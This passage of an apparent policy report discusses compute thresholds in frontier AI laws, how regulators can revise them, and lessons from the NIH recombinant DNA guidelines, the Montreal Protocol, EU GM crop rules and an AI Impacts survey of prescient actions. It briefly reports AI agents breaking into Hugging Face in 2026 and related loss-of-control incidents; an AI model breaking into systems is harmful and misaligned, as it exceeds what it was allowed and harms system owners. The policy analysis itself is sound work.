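That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one. The further training that turned the base model into R1 added comparatively little compute. A developer could therefore come close to the best models of early 2025 without crossing either threshold. New York's legislators tried to cover such models with a rule on distillation, then removed it. CSIS doubts that the rule would have worked for long, since developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

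It is harder to tell whether the threshold now covers too many models. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had projected about 30 by the start of 2027. The low count probably reflects secrecy more than slow growth, because it includes no model from Anthropic or Google. Companies know their own compute figures, so the law can still work, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has wrongly treated itself as below the threshold.

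An outdated threshold does less damage if someone can change it quickly. The laws differ widely on this:

- **EU:** The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, or designate a single model below it.
- **South Korea:** The government can change the compute figure by decree. The condition that a model be state of the art also adjusts by itself.
- **New York:** Regulators can make rules to implement the Act, but the threshold is in the statute, so they probably can't change it.
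- **California:** The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them.
- **Illinois:** The emergency management agency must send the legislature a yearly report with any recommended updates, but the first is not due until January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.

The DNA guidelines show how regulators can correct a rule based on a wrong guess. The 1976 version had no procedure for revision, and by 1978 the NIH had found it unnecessarily restrictive. The revised guidelines let anyone propose a change, which the NIH had to publish at least 30 days before an advisory committee debated it in public. The agency's director then decided whether to adopt it. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

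In January 1980, the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. It relaxed the rules again in November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. The scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The early caution probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

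The NIH could do this because its rules were guidelines rather than a law passed by Congress. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, had wanted to avoid inflexible national legislation, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The same flexibility can let a friendly administration weaken a rule without new evidence, as happened to Biden's executive order. Public notice, open debate and a committee with outside members made that harder at the NIH.

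Evidence can also support stricter rules. Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty's drafters provided for periodic assessments because they were unsure of the science. Those assessments soon justified faster cuts. The evidence on AI agents in 2026 supported stricter rules too. California's procedure is poorly suited to adopting them, because a recommendation takes effect only if legislators act on it despite the same lobbying that narrowed SB 53.

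Europe's experience with genetically modified crops strengthens the objection. The 1990 directive allowed simpler procedures once authorities had enough experience, and the Commission later adapted the information requirements, adding a separate list for higher plants, as CORDIS's *Commission Directive on the deliberate release into the environment* describes. But from late 1998 to 2004, opposition from several governments stopped the EU from approving any new modified crop, although no one had shown that the approved crops were causing serious harm. A permission rule can let opponents block a technology for reasons other than safety. Disclosure rules carry much less of this risk, which is one reason to start with them.

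### What surveys of foresighted action found

Researchers have found few clear examples of people who acted long before a danger arrived. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases. One researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead of a severe, new threat, based on a complex prediction, with little support from other scientists and little feedback on whether their solution was working. The number of years made up almost half of the score.

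The cases in the AI Impacts survey scored 5.6 on average. The highest score, 7.11, went to efforts against antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in 1945. No case matched the 7.24 given to the survey's benchmark, the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions from helping Nazi Germany. The Asilomar conference scored 5.70, partly because the danger it addressed could have appeared immediately. AI Impacts found no clear example of prescient action, but concluded that six cases deserved more study.

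These scores are rough, because the survey's high estimates were on average 80% above its low ones. The survey also covered individuals and projects as well as government rules, and its test was very demanding. Frontier AI laws would score badly on years of lead time, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, but a safety rule can be useful even if it arrives only a year before the danger.

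The more relevant finding is that even cases that seemed to offer no feedback usually did. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for example, could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggested that either people preparing for advanced AI will also get useful feedback, or AI is an unusual case in which they must succeed the first time. The break-ins of 2026 support the more hopeful view for cyberattacks and loss of control, because they revealed weaknesses without killing anyone. They reveal much less about biological weapons, where the first real failure could be the catastrophe.

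Lists of foresighted actions also suffer from selection bias. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI*, Carl Shulman listed cases in which people had acted on predictions ten or more years ahead, and warned that many were known because they had proved prescient or influential. The same is true of the four earlier rules, so their success does not show that early safety rules usually last. Historians still write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked, while early rules that failed or proved unnecessary are easier to forget.
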